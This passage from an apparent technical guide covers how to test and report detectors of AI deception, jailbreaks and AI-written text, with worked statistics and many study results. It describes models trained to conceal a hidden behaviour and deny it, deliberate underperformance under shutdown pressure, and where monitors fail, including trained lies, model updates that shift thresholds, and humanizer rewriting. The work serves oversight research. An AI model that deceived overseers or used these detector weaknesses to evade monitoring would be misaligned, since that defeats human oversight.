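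A test on a source that contributed nothing to training is even stricter. Zhang and colleagues tested probes that read only the end of the prompt and measured an average AUC of 0.93 on new items from the training sources and 0.79 on a separate source. Both results can properly be called "held out", so a reader can't tell from that phrase alone which test the publisher ran.

### Tuning on the test set

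Choosing a threshold after seeing the test scores can make the FPR look lower than it is. Suppose a tester sets the threshold just above the highest score among 100 harmless items. The measured FPR is 0%, but a new harmless item from the same source is as likely as any of those 100 to have the highest score of all 101. The expected FPR on new items is therefore 1/101, or about 1%.

The review of Lyme tests found that researchers had often chosen the threshold after the study was done. Choosing it on separate data avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold of their classifier for harmful requests so that it flagged at most 5% of 90 benign prompts, then fixed it before the final tests. It flagged 4.4% of those prompts and 4.7% of 500 new ones, still under the 5% limit.

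If there is too little data to set some aside, the tester can choose the threshold on one half of the items, measure the result on the other half, and repeat this with different splits. Barrios and Barrios did this for the image-size rule. The best threshold was 640 pixels in 197 of 200 splits, and the accuracy on the other halves was 82.3%, so the rule's success did not come from tuning the threshold.

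Using the test results to choose a probe's layer or a monitor's prompt causes the same problem as using them to choose a threshold. The problem gets worse as more options are tried.

### The model, the language and the length of the text

A test result applies only to the model tested. Smith and colleagues give an example from an early version of a deception dataset, in which the user says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon and asks for a single letter. The dataset labels a wrong answer as deception. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so on purpose, which is not really deceptive. Another model might give the wrong letter without saying so. Whether the label is correct therefore depends on the model, and testers need to read some transcripts from each model they add.

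The model's name doesn't always identify what the tester monitored. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probe on an original model, fine-tuned that model, and then scored the fine-tuned model's replies by running them through the original. They found that retraining the probe on the fine-tuned model's activations made no meaningful difference to the rate of undetected deception, but a user can't assume the same without checking. The detector's version also matters. Mishra and colleagues reported that they ran Llama Guard 3 from a public copy because Meta restricts access to the original weights.

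Text length can change a result even when the detector doesn't use length as a shortcut. *ReasoningShield* (2025) compares unsafe answers in two common test sets with unsafe reasoning by models. Most of the answers are under 500 tokens. The reasoning can run to more than 3,000, with the harmful part in the middle and sometimes a safe conclusion after it. If a guard classifier has been tested only on short answers, its TPR on this kind of reasoning is unknown.

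A report should describe the harmless items in the same way. Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms on 500 benign prompts, all English instructions of 4 to 19 words. For 173 of them, the original task included extra text, such as a sentence to rewrite, that the test left out. A user can infer little from the 4.7% FPR on these prompts about how often the classifier would flag a long contract in Portuguese. The experiment compared several methods on identical prompts, so this limit is not a criticism of it.

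### Who ran the test

The maker of a detector usually controls every condition described so far, and has a reason to choose those that give better results. This can happen without any dishonesty, because people tend to test a tool on the problem they built it to solve.

Researchers who criticise other people's detectors can also test their own under conditions that favour it. Von Klinski and colleagues designed three tests, which all the earlier probes failed in some way, and then introduced their own probe, which passes all three. Its training data includes answers that conflict with instructions, which is close to what one of the tests measures. The earlier probes' failures are still informative, but the new probe needs a test designed by someone else.

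Outside testers bring different risks, since they may use an old version of the detector or a setting that its maker advises against. A report should therefore say who chose the test items, who ran the detector, who paid for the test, and whether the maker saw the results before publication.

### Sentences that disclose the conditions

Missing descriptions are a warning sign. Lijmer and colleagues found diagnostic odds ratios 1.4 times as high in studies that did not describe the people tested, and 1.7 times as high in those that gave no criteria for the test. Most conditions can be described in a sentence or two. The examples below come from an invented test of a probe that detects lies by a customer-service chatbot.

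| Condition | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Case selection | "The 4,000 honest replies are a random sample of March traffic. We left out 310 replies on which our two annotators disagreed." |
| Label | "A reply is a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gave five times out of five when it had no incentive to lie. The annotators did not see the probe's scores." |
| Origin of positives | "The prompt asked for deception in 250 of the 400 lies. The model told the other 150 unprompted, and we report them separately." |
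| Shortcuts | "Reply length alone has an AUC of 0.71 and word frequencies 0.83, compared with 0.91 for the probe. On pairs matched for length, the probe's AUC is 0.86." |
| Overlap | "No customer or prompt template appears in both the training and test data. We searched for paraphrases as well as exact copies." |
| Threshold | "We set the threshold on 2,000 other honest replies before scoring the test items." |
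| Model | "The probe reads layer 40 of the March release, with the production system prompt. We have not tested later releases." |
| Language and length | "All replies are in English and between 20 and 400 words long, with a median of 90." |
| Tester | "The team that built the probe chose the items and ran the test. Nobody outside the company has repeated it." |

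## Giving the uncertainty of each figure

Testing a detector on a second sample of items from the same source would give slightly different figures. A 95% interval shows how large these chance differences are likely to be. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true value.

### The standard error of an AUC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, gave a formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUC that needs only the AUC and the size of each group. With A for the AUC, n₁ for the number of positives and n₀ for the number of negatives:

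SE² = (A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)) / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Both depend on the shape of the scores, but these approximations are usually close enough:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an AUC of 0.92 from 50 positives and 50 negatives, A² is 0.846, Q₁ is 0.852 and Q₂ is 0.882. The formula's numerator is 2.07. Dividing it by 2,500 gives 0.00083, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.029. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUC, from 0.86 to 0.98. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread for positives and negatives, a detector at the lower end catches about a fifth of positives at an FPR of 1%, and one at the upper end catches about 70%.

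| Positives | Negatives | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.79 to 1.05 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.86 to 0.98 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.89 to 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.91 to 0.93 |

The third row shows that thousands of extra negatives can't make up for a shortage of positives. The first row's interval extends above 1, the maximum possible AUC, because the formula produces symmetrical intervals. Calculating the interval on the log-odds of the AUC and converting back avoids this. It gives 0.66 to 0.99 for the first row and 0.84 to 0.96 for the second.

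### Comparing two detectors on the same items

If two detectors score the same items, their AUCs tend to rise and fall together, because a sample with many easy items helps both. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, uses this correlation to narrow the interval for the difference. With r for the correlation between the two AUCs:

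SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Suppose a second detector has an AUC of 0.88 on 50 positives and 50 negatives. If the two detectors were tested on different items, the lead of 0.04 would be uncertain by 0.09 in either direction. If both scored the same items and r were 0.6, the uncertainty would be 0.06, which is still too large to show which detector is better.

Most software now uses a method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988, which is the default in Stata's *roctab* command. It requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The program lists the share of negatives that each positive outscores, and the share of positives that outscore each negative. The average of either list is the AUC, and the spread within the lists gives the standard error. With two detectors, the program also uses how closely their lists agree to calculate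 the correlation between the two AUCs.

A publisher comparing two detectors should give the interval for the difference between their scores, because overlapping intervals for the separate scores don't settle whether the detectors differ. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) does this for a probe that reads a model's activations to predict when an irrelevant detail in a physics problem will lower the model's confidence in the right answer. The test used 135 families of problems, each with four versions that differ only in the irrelevant detail. The probe's AUC was 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier that used only the uncertainty in the model's output. The interval for the difference of 0.033 ran from −0.074 to 0.141, which includes zero, so the test could not show that reading activations improved the prediction.

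### Related items and the bootstrap

The methods above treat every item as independent, but the bootstrap is easier to adapt to related items. The tester draws a new test set from the old one at random, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the figure, repeat both steps thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the items come in groups, such as turns of a conversation or attempts at one task, the tester draws whole groups instead of single items.

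Resampling single items from grouped data makes the interval too narrow. Suppose a test has 400 harmless turns, 16 from each of 25 conversations, and false alarms within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2. The turns then estimate the false positive rate only as precisely as 400 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 100 independent turns would, so the interval should be twice as wide as one that ignores the grouping.

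Mishra, Sharma and Kumar resampled whole families 10,000 times and got an interval of 0.675 to 0.838 for their probe's AUC. The Hanley and McNeil formula, counting each family as one item, gives 0.68 to 0.84. Even families may be too small a unit, because 71% of them shared a cluster of similar templates with families in the probe's training data.

Gao resampled medical specialties when testing monitors on high-stakes inputs, because questions from the same specialty resemble each other. With false alarms limited to 5%, adding activations to text features raised TPR by 26 percentage points, with an interval of 15 to 43. At the 10% limit, the gain was 8 points, with an interval of −2 to 22, so the evidence that activations help is much weaker there.

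### Error rates and the rule of three

A TPR or FPR is a count divided by a number of items, so the binomial distribution gives an exact confidence interval for it if the items are independent. In the 95% interval of Clopper and Pearson (1934), the upper limit is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of the observed count or fewer, and the lower limit is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of the observed count or more.

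Small groups give wide intervals. In the jailbreak tests by Tehabsim and colleagues on Llama-2, the detector MTK caught 14 of 19 persuasive prompts written by GPT-3.5, a TPR of 74% with an exact interval of 49% to 91%. It caught 384 of 500 prompts from the PAIR family, a TPR of 77% with an interval of 73% to 80%. A table that prints both rates to three decimal places hides this difference in precision.

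Testers who find no false alarms often report an FPR of 0%. The true FPR could be higher, and we can calculate by how much. With a true FPR of p, the chance of no false alarm in n independent negatives is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest FPR that is still plausible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is close to the exact value once n reaches about 30.

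| Negatives tested, with no false alarm | Highest plausible FPR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 495 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The row for 495 applies to Pangram and GPTZero in Epoch AI's test, though the bound is optimistic because the passages came from only 99 authors.

A claim that the FPR is below 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 negatives with no false alarms. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 4,700 negatives, and two raise it to 6,300. The tester should plan for more than the minimum, because a detector with a true FPR of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 negatives.

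### Ten articles from the Authors Guild

*Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a very small test by the Authors Guild, a US organisation for writers, which ran ten of its own articles through five AI-text detectors. Each detector returned what it presented as the percentage of the text written by AI, or the percentage written by humans, which the Guild converted to an AI percentage. The articles all dated from 2022 or earlier, so their AI percentages should all have been low.

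| Detector | Scores on the ten articles |
|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% on all ten |
| Originality.ai | 0% on eight, 1% on two |
| Grammarly | 0% on eight, 7% and 9% on the others |
| ZeroGPT | 5% to 76%, with four above 50% |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71% to 100% |

The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes the result more strongly than ten articles can justify. With no false alarms in ten, Pangram's false positive rate on such articles could be as high as 26%. The test also can't be used to rank Pangram, Originality.ai and Grammarly, because none gave a score that would worry a publisher.

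A test of only ten articles can't show that a good detector is safe to use, but it is enough to reject a very bad one, such as Sidekicker.ai. If a score above 50% counts as an alarm, Sidekicker.ai raised false alarms on all ten articles, and the same calculation in reverse puts its FPR at 74% or more. ZeroGPT raised four false alarms, which gives an exact interval of 12% to 74%.

These bounds apply only to articles like the ones tested. All ten came from one organisation, and most were news items about publishing or the law, so the bounds are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on students' essays or novels. As The Decoder points out, the test included no AI-written text, so it couldn't measure how much AI-written text the detectors miss.

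### When the measured AUC is 1.00

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) present a tool that scores a language model's safety from 0 to 100. One model questions the target model about a set of scenarios, and another grades the conversations. To check that the scores respond to safety, they compared ordinary models with copies modified to stop refusing harmful requests, running each version ten times. In their main configuration, the AUC was 1.00 for two of the three model sizes, with a bootstrap interval of 1.000 to 1.000.

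When every ordinary run scores higher than every modified run, the bootstrap gives the AUC an interval of zero width, which can't be right for a test with 20 scores. The bootstrap only reuses the observed scores, so the two groups stay separated in every resample and the AUC is always 1. This would happen even with two runs per group. The Hanley and McNeil formula also fails, because its standard error is zero when the AUC is 1.

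A lower bound on the AUC comes from pairing each ordinary run with the modified run of the same number. The ten pairs are independent, and each has probability A, the true AUC, of being in the right order. Complete separation requires all ten pairs to be in the right order, so its probability is at most A¹⁰. If A were below 0.74, this probability would be less than 5%. The observed complete separation therefore supports an AUC of at least 0.74, with 95% confidence. If the scores are assumed to be normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the bound rises to about 0.90.

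Even these bounds cover only the variation between reruns. At each size, the ten runs per group repeat one pair of models on the same eight scenarios, so more reruns would not show whether the tool separates other models or works with other scenarios. Changing the models that ask the questions and grade the answers lowered the AUC to as low as 0.89, with an interval of 0.71 to 1.00. Gautam and colleagues therefore limit their claims and treat the tool as a new instrument if the scenarios, questioner or grader change. Their result still shows that the tool responds to a large difference in safety, which is what the check was designed to test.

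### Certifying a threshold

A threshold also comes from a sample, so it has its own uncertainty. Simply setting it to flag 5% of a calibration set gives a true FPR above 5% about half the time. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that, with 200 calibration prompts, the FPR on new prompts of the same kind could reach about 9% by chance.

To be 95% confident that the true FPR is within a limit, the tester has to choose a stricter threshold. The strictest choice based on the data is the highest score among the m calibration negatives, with an alarm only for scores above it. With α for the FPR limit, this threshold is too low only if all m negatives happened to miss the top α of the score distribution. The chance of that is (1 − α)ᵐ, and keeping it to 5% or less requires:

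m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

This gives a minimum of 29 independent negatives for a false positive rate (FPR) limit of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer negatives, no threshold based on the observed scores can provide the guarantee. Gao's browser-agent test had 23 negatives, so the policy was to raise no alarms, and Gao did not count the resulting FPR of zero as a success.

The minimum of 59 negatives is enough for the guarantee, but the detector then catches far fewer positives. With the threshold at the highest of the 59 scores, the true FPR averages 1 in 60, or 1.7%, which is well below the 5% limit. At an FPR of 1.7%, the example detector catches 45% of positives, compared with 64% at 5%. With 1,000 negatives, the tester can set the threshold at the 39th highest score and still have 95% confidence that the true FPR is within the limit. The average FPR is then 3.9%,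 at which the detector catches 59% of positives.

The negatives have to be independent examples of whatever the detector flags. If it flags whole conversations, 59 messages from three conversations count as only three negatives, which is too few to certify an FPR per conversation.

### Choosing the best of many results

The probe with an AUC of 0.760 read layer 18 of a 28-layer model. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar tried every layer and reported the best result, and they state that the interval doesn't account for this selection. The best of many results tends to be partly due to luck, so it is too high on average.

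If all 28 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best layer's measured AUC would on average exceed the true AUC by two standard errors, or about 0.08 here. The real excess is probably smaller, because the layers were scored on the same problems and their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the excess would be about 0.03, nearly as large as the probe's lead over the output-uncertainty classifier.

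The best check is to fix the layer and then test on new items. The same team froze a probe at layer 16 and tested it on 15 families that they built later. Its AUC was 0.820, partly because it gave one type of problem higher scores than the other. Within the two types, the AUC was 0.667 and 0.688, but the groups were too small to show whether the probe works within each type.

If there are no fresh items, the tester can use nested cross-validation, which means choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another, over repeated splits, as with the choice of a threshold. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar chose their probe's other settings this way, but not its layer. Publishing the AUC of every layer also lets readers see whether the best result is much higher than those of nearby layers.

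A detector's AUC can also depend on its random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. In MTK, the seed determines the reference prompts, the sampled attacks and part of the scoring model. MTK's developers released it with one seed for each of four chat models. Tehabsim and colleagues compared these with other seeds, and by mean AUC the released seed ranked second of 50 runs for Llama-2 and first for the other three models. They draw no inference about why the developers chose these seeds. The high rankings need not reflect deliberate selection, since developers who tune a program while keeping one seed fixed can end up with settings that suit that seed. A user who runs MTK with another seed should expect a lower AUC.

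The mean AUC varied fairly little between seeds, but the TPR for single attack families could vary enormously. With one lucky seed, MTK had a TPR of 100% on the 500 SAA prompts with Mistral, for which the rule of three gives a lower bound of 99.4%. With other seeds, the TPR was as low as 0%. The bound applies to new prompts with the same seed and doesn't account for variation between seeds. A publisher should run several seeds and report the median and range.

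### What intervals leave out

An interval covers sampling error, the chance differences between samples from the same source, but not wrong labels or a change of data. Testing a jailbreak detector on 100,000 recipe requests would give a very narrow interval for its FPR on recipe requests, but that interval would be almost useless to a user whose customers ask about chemistry. Tehabsim and colleagues note that their bootstrap intervals don't measure how well detectors handle new jailbreak strategies.

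A certified threshold has the same limitation. In Gao's test, the AgentDojo monitor that used only activations went well over its 10% FPR limit, even though 100 calibration negatives had supported 95% confidence that its FPR was at most 8.9%. The calculation was correct, but the bound holds only if the test cases resemble the calibration cases.

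## How far test results have held in use

The best way to find out how well a test result holds in use is to measure the detector again on labelled items from real traffic. These are scarce, since an operator who never reviews unflagged items doesn't learn what the detector missed. Most of the published evidence comes instead from a second laboratory test, in which researchers change the kind of lie, the source of the text or the model being monitored, and compare the new accuracy with the old.

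When researchers choose what to change in a test, it is fairly clear what changed. But the change may be harsher or milder than the one a user will meet.

### New kinds of lie

Several later studies build on the deception probes that Apollo Research published in 2025. Apollo paired true statements with two system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message), one telling the model to be honest and the other to be deceptive. It then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two conditions using the model's activations on the statement itself.

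Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give Apollo's reported result as a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. When they repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute, they found a discrepancy in Apollo's released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the TPR to 73.2%, with the kind of lie unchanged.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used Apollo's design to train five probes on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, with training data drawn from 306 true facts. On held-out facts, the probes' AUCs ranged from 0.948 to 1.000. Bajwa and Poesio then tested the probes on two collections of lies that other researchers had built.

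In the AI Liar collection, the honest and deceptive versions of a scenario contain the same answer. For example, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and only the system prompt shows whether that is true. The five probes had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.99 on this collection. In the other collection, Roleplaying, the system prompt stays the same and the answer changes. A student who wants more time for an assignment either admits to poor planning or makes up a story about a grandmother's surgery. The same probes had AUCs of 0.55 to 0.71 on Roleplaying.

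Bajwa and Poesio suggest that AI Liar was easier because it resembles the training data, in which the same words also appeared in different contexts. When they pooled the two collections, the AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, and the probes caught 2% to 8% of lies at an FPR of 1%. The pooled figures mostly reflect Roleplaying, which supplied 742 of the 796 examples. AI Liar has only 27 honest examples, too few to measure a TPR at a 1% FPR.

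The same study trained probes for two other targets, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). For each target, the table shows a probe that had or tied for the highest AUC on new items from its training source.

| Target | New test items | AUC, training source | AUC, new items | TPR at 1% FPR, training source | TPR at 1% FPR, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
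| Deception | AI Liar | 1.000 | 0.974 | – | – |
| Deception | Roleplaying | 1.000 | 0.706 | – | 8% |
| High stakes | Real conversations with a chatbot | 0.996 | 0.755 | 94% | 7% |
| Sycophancy | False claims about arithmetic | 0.976 | 0.879 | 86% | 20% |

The high-stakes row is the closest to a field test, because people wrote those conversations, whereas a language model wrote the training prompts. A language model also labelled the conversations, so some of the drop in performance may come from labelling errors. The arithmetic items in the sycophancy row follow the same template as the training items, in which a professor states a belief and asks for the model's view. On these items the AUC fell by only 0.10, but the TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 86% to 20%.

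Bajwa and Poesio think their probes did worse than earlier ones mainly because their model was small, but size probably isn't the whole explanation. Apollo's probe, which had an AUC of 0.964 on Roleplaying, did use a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters. But McKenzie and colleagues, whose high-stakes data Bajwa and Poesio used, measured the same probe on models of three sizes, and its AUC rose only from 0.887 at 8 billion parameters to 0.916 at 70 billion. On the real conversations in the table, their 70-billion-parameter version had an AUC of about 0.96, which was 0.2 higher than the small model's probe.

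### Training on many kinds of lie

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to remedy this by training on a wider range of lies, with about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. They built 12 settings that push a model to contradict the answer it gave when asked neutrally, including one where a chess program faces possible shutdown if it plays too well and another where a public relations assistant has to protect a client.

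The researchers built their detectors by fine-tuning models from Google's Gemma-3 family rather than by using probes. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow task, in this case reading a transcript and answering whether it contained a lie. They trained each detector on half of the lie types and tested it on both halves. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning.

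If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 would catch 50% of lies at an FPR of 1%, and one with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 would catch 6% to 9%. More training didn't close the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and the improvement didn't carry over to new types of lie.

Detectors trained on one type of lie sometimes worked on another. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to produce ASCII art also detected models that lost at chess on purpose, and both lies involve a claim of inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other types almost never recognised deliberate underperformance. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did.

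Labelling problems may explain part of the gap. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. A detector can learn quirks in how one type of lie was labelled and score well on that type, but those quirks won't help it detect other types.

Larger models did much better without fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it about the transcripts. Some of those transcripts include a system prompt that tells the model to lie, which makes the question easy for anyone who reads the whole text. Hopkins and colleagues stress that all their settings were controlled experiments and that they did not test strategic deception in actual use.

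### Lies that come from training

The lies discussed so far came from models that were told or pressured to lie. Developers worry more about a model that has learned during training to conceal something. Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lies with lies they had trained into models.

For the prompted lies, the researchers took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again with one of 128 prompts, half encouraging lying and half encouraging honesty. This gave about 5,000 test items, which they ran on 31 models. For the trained lies, they produced 13 models, each with a hidden behaviour that it denies when asked. One kind assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine endings, but if the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says it has no information.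 The researchers consider this denial a lie rather than a reflex because the model's written reasoning mentions both the belief and the plan to deny it.

They report balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, for which guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, three detectors that read activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. On trained lies, the medians were:

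- 0.50 for a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions
- 0.52 for Apollo's probe
- 0.65 for a new probe, trained on replies followed by a question about whether the model had lied.

A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The test gave it an advantage because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

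To see whether the training itself was responsible, Cooney and colleagues also prompted models to keep the same secret about the user's gender. Apollo's probe and the answer-probability classifier failed on these prompted lies too, so the unfamiliar kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The new probe worked well when the secret came from a prompt but much worse when it came from training, so a developer who tested it only on prompted lies would not have seen the drop.

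Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so the falls could come from a badly placed threshold, worse ranking, or both. The falls are large enough that Cooney and colleagues rule out using current detectors to make confident claims about what a model believes, though they think a detector could still help as one auditing tool among several.

### New kinds of text

Detectors of AI-written text have a better record. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, in six genres from novels to restaurant reviews. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a matching passage for each human passage.

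| Detector | Highest FPR in any genre | Highest miss rate in any genre, for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.75% | 2.0% |
| Originality.ai | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| RoBERTa | 78% | 51% |

RoBERTa, an open-source detector trained on output from the 2019 model GPT-2, flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages as AI-written, depending on the genre. The comparison with the commercial detectors doesn't isolate the effect of the training data's age, because they differ from RoBERTa in other ways too, but it does show that detectors of that generation are too unreliable to use on current text.

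One weakness of the commercial results is that Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold separately for each genre, using the same passages on which they measured the errors. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a review that scored 0.01 counted as AI-written while a chapter that scored 0.99 counted as human. A user who sets one threshold for all genres can't reproduce this. Separate thresholds probably made little difference for Pangram on longer texts, because the scores of human and AI passages lay close to opposite ends of the scale, and fixed thresholds also gave error rates near zero.

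Epoch AI's test, described in the first section, used newer versions of the three commercial detectors and AI-written passages that were harder to detect, in which models imitated known authors. Pangram missed 10.1% of these passages and Originality.ai missed 18%, several times their highest miss rates in the earlier study. Counting "Mixed" verdicts as detections lowers Pangram's miss rate to 6.1%, which is still three times its highest rate in the earlier study.

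False alarms changed much less. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 3.8%. This makes sense, because the human passages in both tests were ordinary published or posted writing, while the AI passages went from imitating a passage's content to imitating a person's style, a change any chatbot user can make with a single instruction.

Jabarian and Imas also ran AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to escape detection. Pangram's miss rate stayed low, while Originality.ai and GPTZero were more vulnerable. Pangram's resistance to one method of evasion did not guarantee resistance to another. Jabarian and Imas don't expect their results to last and recommend repeated public audits because detectors, language models and humanizers all keep changing.

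Both tests measured false alarms only on old text, because nobody can be sure that a recent essay is entirely human. But many students now correct their grammar with AI tools, so an FPR measured on novels published before 2000 is a poor guide to how often a detector will flag their writing.

### A new model under the same detector

A probe reads the activations of one model. When the developer updates that model, the activations change, even if users keep sending the same prompts.

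Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how model updates affect probes that flag harmful prompts. They trained each probe on 4,000 prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates, testing two of the updates on two datasets each.

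In the worst case, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a million harmless requests a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. A team that checked only the AUC would have concluded that the probe still worked, because the AUC fell by just 0.0058. That was the largest AUC change in any of the 18 comparisons.

The table shows five of the updates. A base model is trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training are two steps that turn it into an assistant.

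| Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | TPR before | TPR after | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to assistant | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | −0.006 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base model to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% | 90% | +0.003 |
| Llama-3-8B assistant to Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3 | 77% | 84% | −0.001 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training | 1.05 | 83% | 84% | 0.000 |
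| Mistral-7B assistant, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% | −0.004 |

(The ratios are averages over 1,000 random divisions of the benign prompts, so the first is 17.4 although the average rates differ by a factor of 15.)

The result in the last row may be the most dangerous for an operator, because detection halved and the only visible sign would have been fewer alarms, which most teams would welcome.

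Across all 18 comparisons, the FPR at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. The starting model seems to matter, since the FPR at least doubled in nine of the ten comparisons that began with a base model but in only one of the eight that began with a model already trained as an assistant. Chatbot operators usually start with a model already trained as an assistant. However, Shire and Kim warn against attributing the difference to the kind of update, because the datasets and prompt format also differed between the two halves of their study.

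The FPR at least doubled in ten comparisons with the stricter threshold, set for an FPR of 1%, but in only five with a threshold set for 5%.

Shire and Kim also trained one model on different kinds of data to see how each affected the threshold. After 25 training steps, the FPR at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with a dataset about safe and unsafe answers. Both kinds of training moved the activations almost at right angles to the direction that the probe reads. But the safety training moved them further, and slightly more along that direction, which was enough to push many benign prompts over the threshold.

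### Checking and re-setting the threshold after an update

The damage mostly came from a change in the average and spread of the benign scores. This gives the operator a way to estimate it without new labels. They run stored benign prompts through the old and new models and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores each time. With T for the threshold, Q(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution above x, and subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after the update:

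estimated change in FPR = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Suppose the example detector runs at a threshold of 2.33, for an FPR of 1%, and an update moves the mean of the benign scores from 0 to 0.5 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated FPR is 6.4%. It would have been 3.4% if the standard deviation had stayed at 1, so even a small change in standard deviation has a large effect on the FPR this far out in the tail.

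Shire and Kim tested this check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. It flagged 92% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved, and passed 90% of the others. A check based on the AUC flagged 2% of those same FPR changes. Counting how many stored benign prompts reached the threshold before and after the update worked about as well as the formula, flagging 94% of the changes and passing 89% of the other cases. The count is noisy because, before the update, only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts reach a threshold set for a 1% FPR.

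Re-setting the threshold on the stored prompts brought the average FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in the nine comparisons where this was tried. It did not always preserve the TPR. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the re-set probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. The table shows 79% for this update because the old threshold led the probe to flag far more prompts, including 15% of the harmless ones.

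All of this evidence comes from laboratory tests of public models with at most 9 billion parameters, and Shire and Kim make no claim about any deployed system. A company that retrains its probe for every release would avoid the problem but would still have to set a new threshold.

### Probes built for Gemini

Google DeepMind's study of its cyberattack probes comes closer to actual use. Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on changes they expected in production, above all in prompt length. They trained most probes only on short prompts. To make the long prompts, they took attack requests and ordinary coding requests from real users and surrounded each with public code until the prompt was close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

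| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 10% | 0% | 1.1% | 82% |
| Selected probe | 9% | 3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

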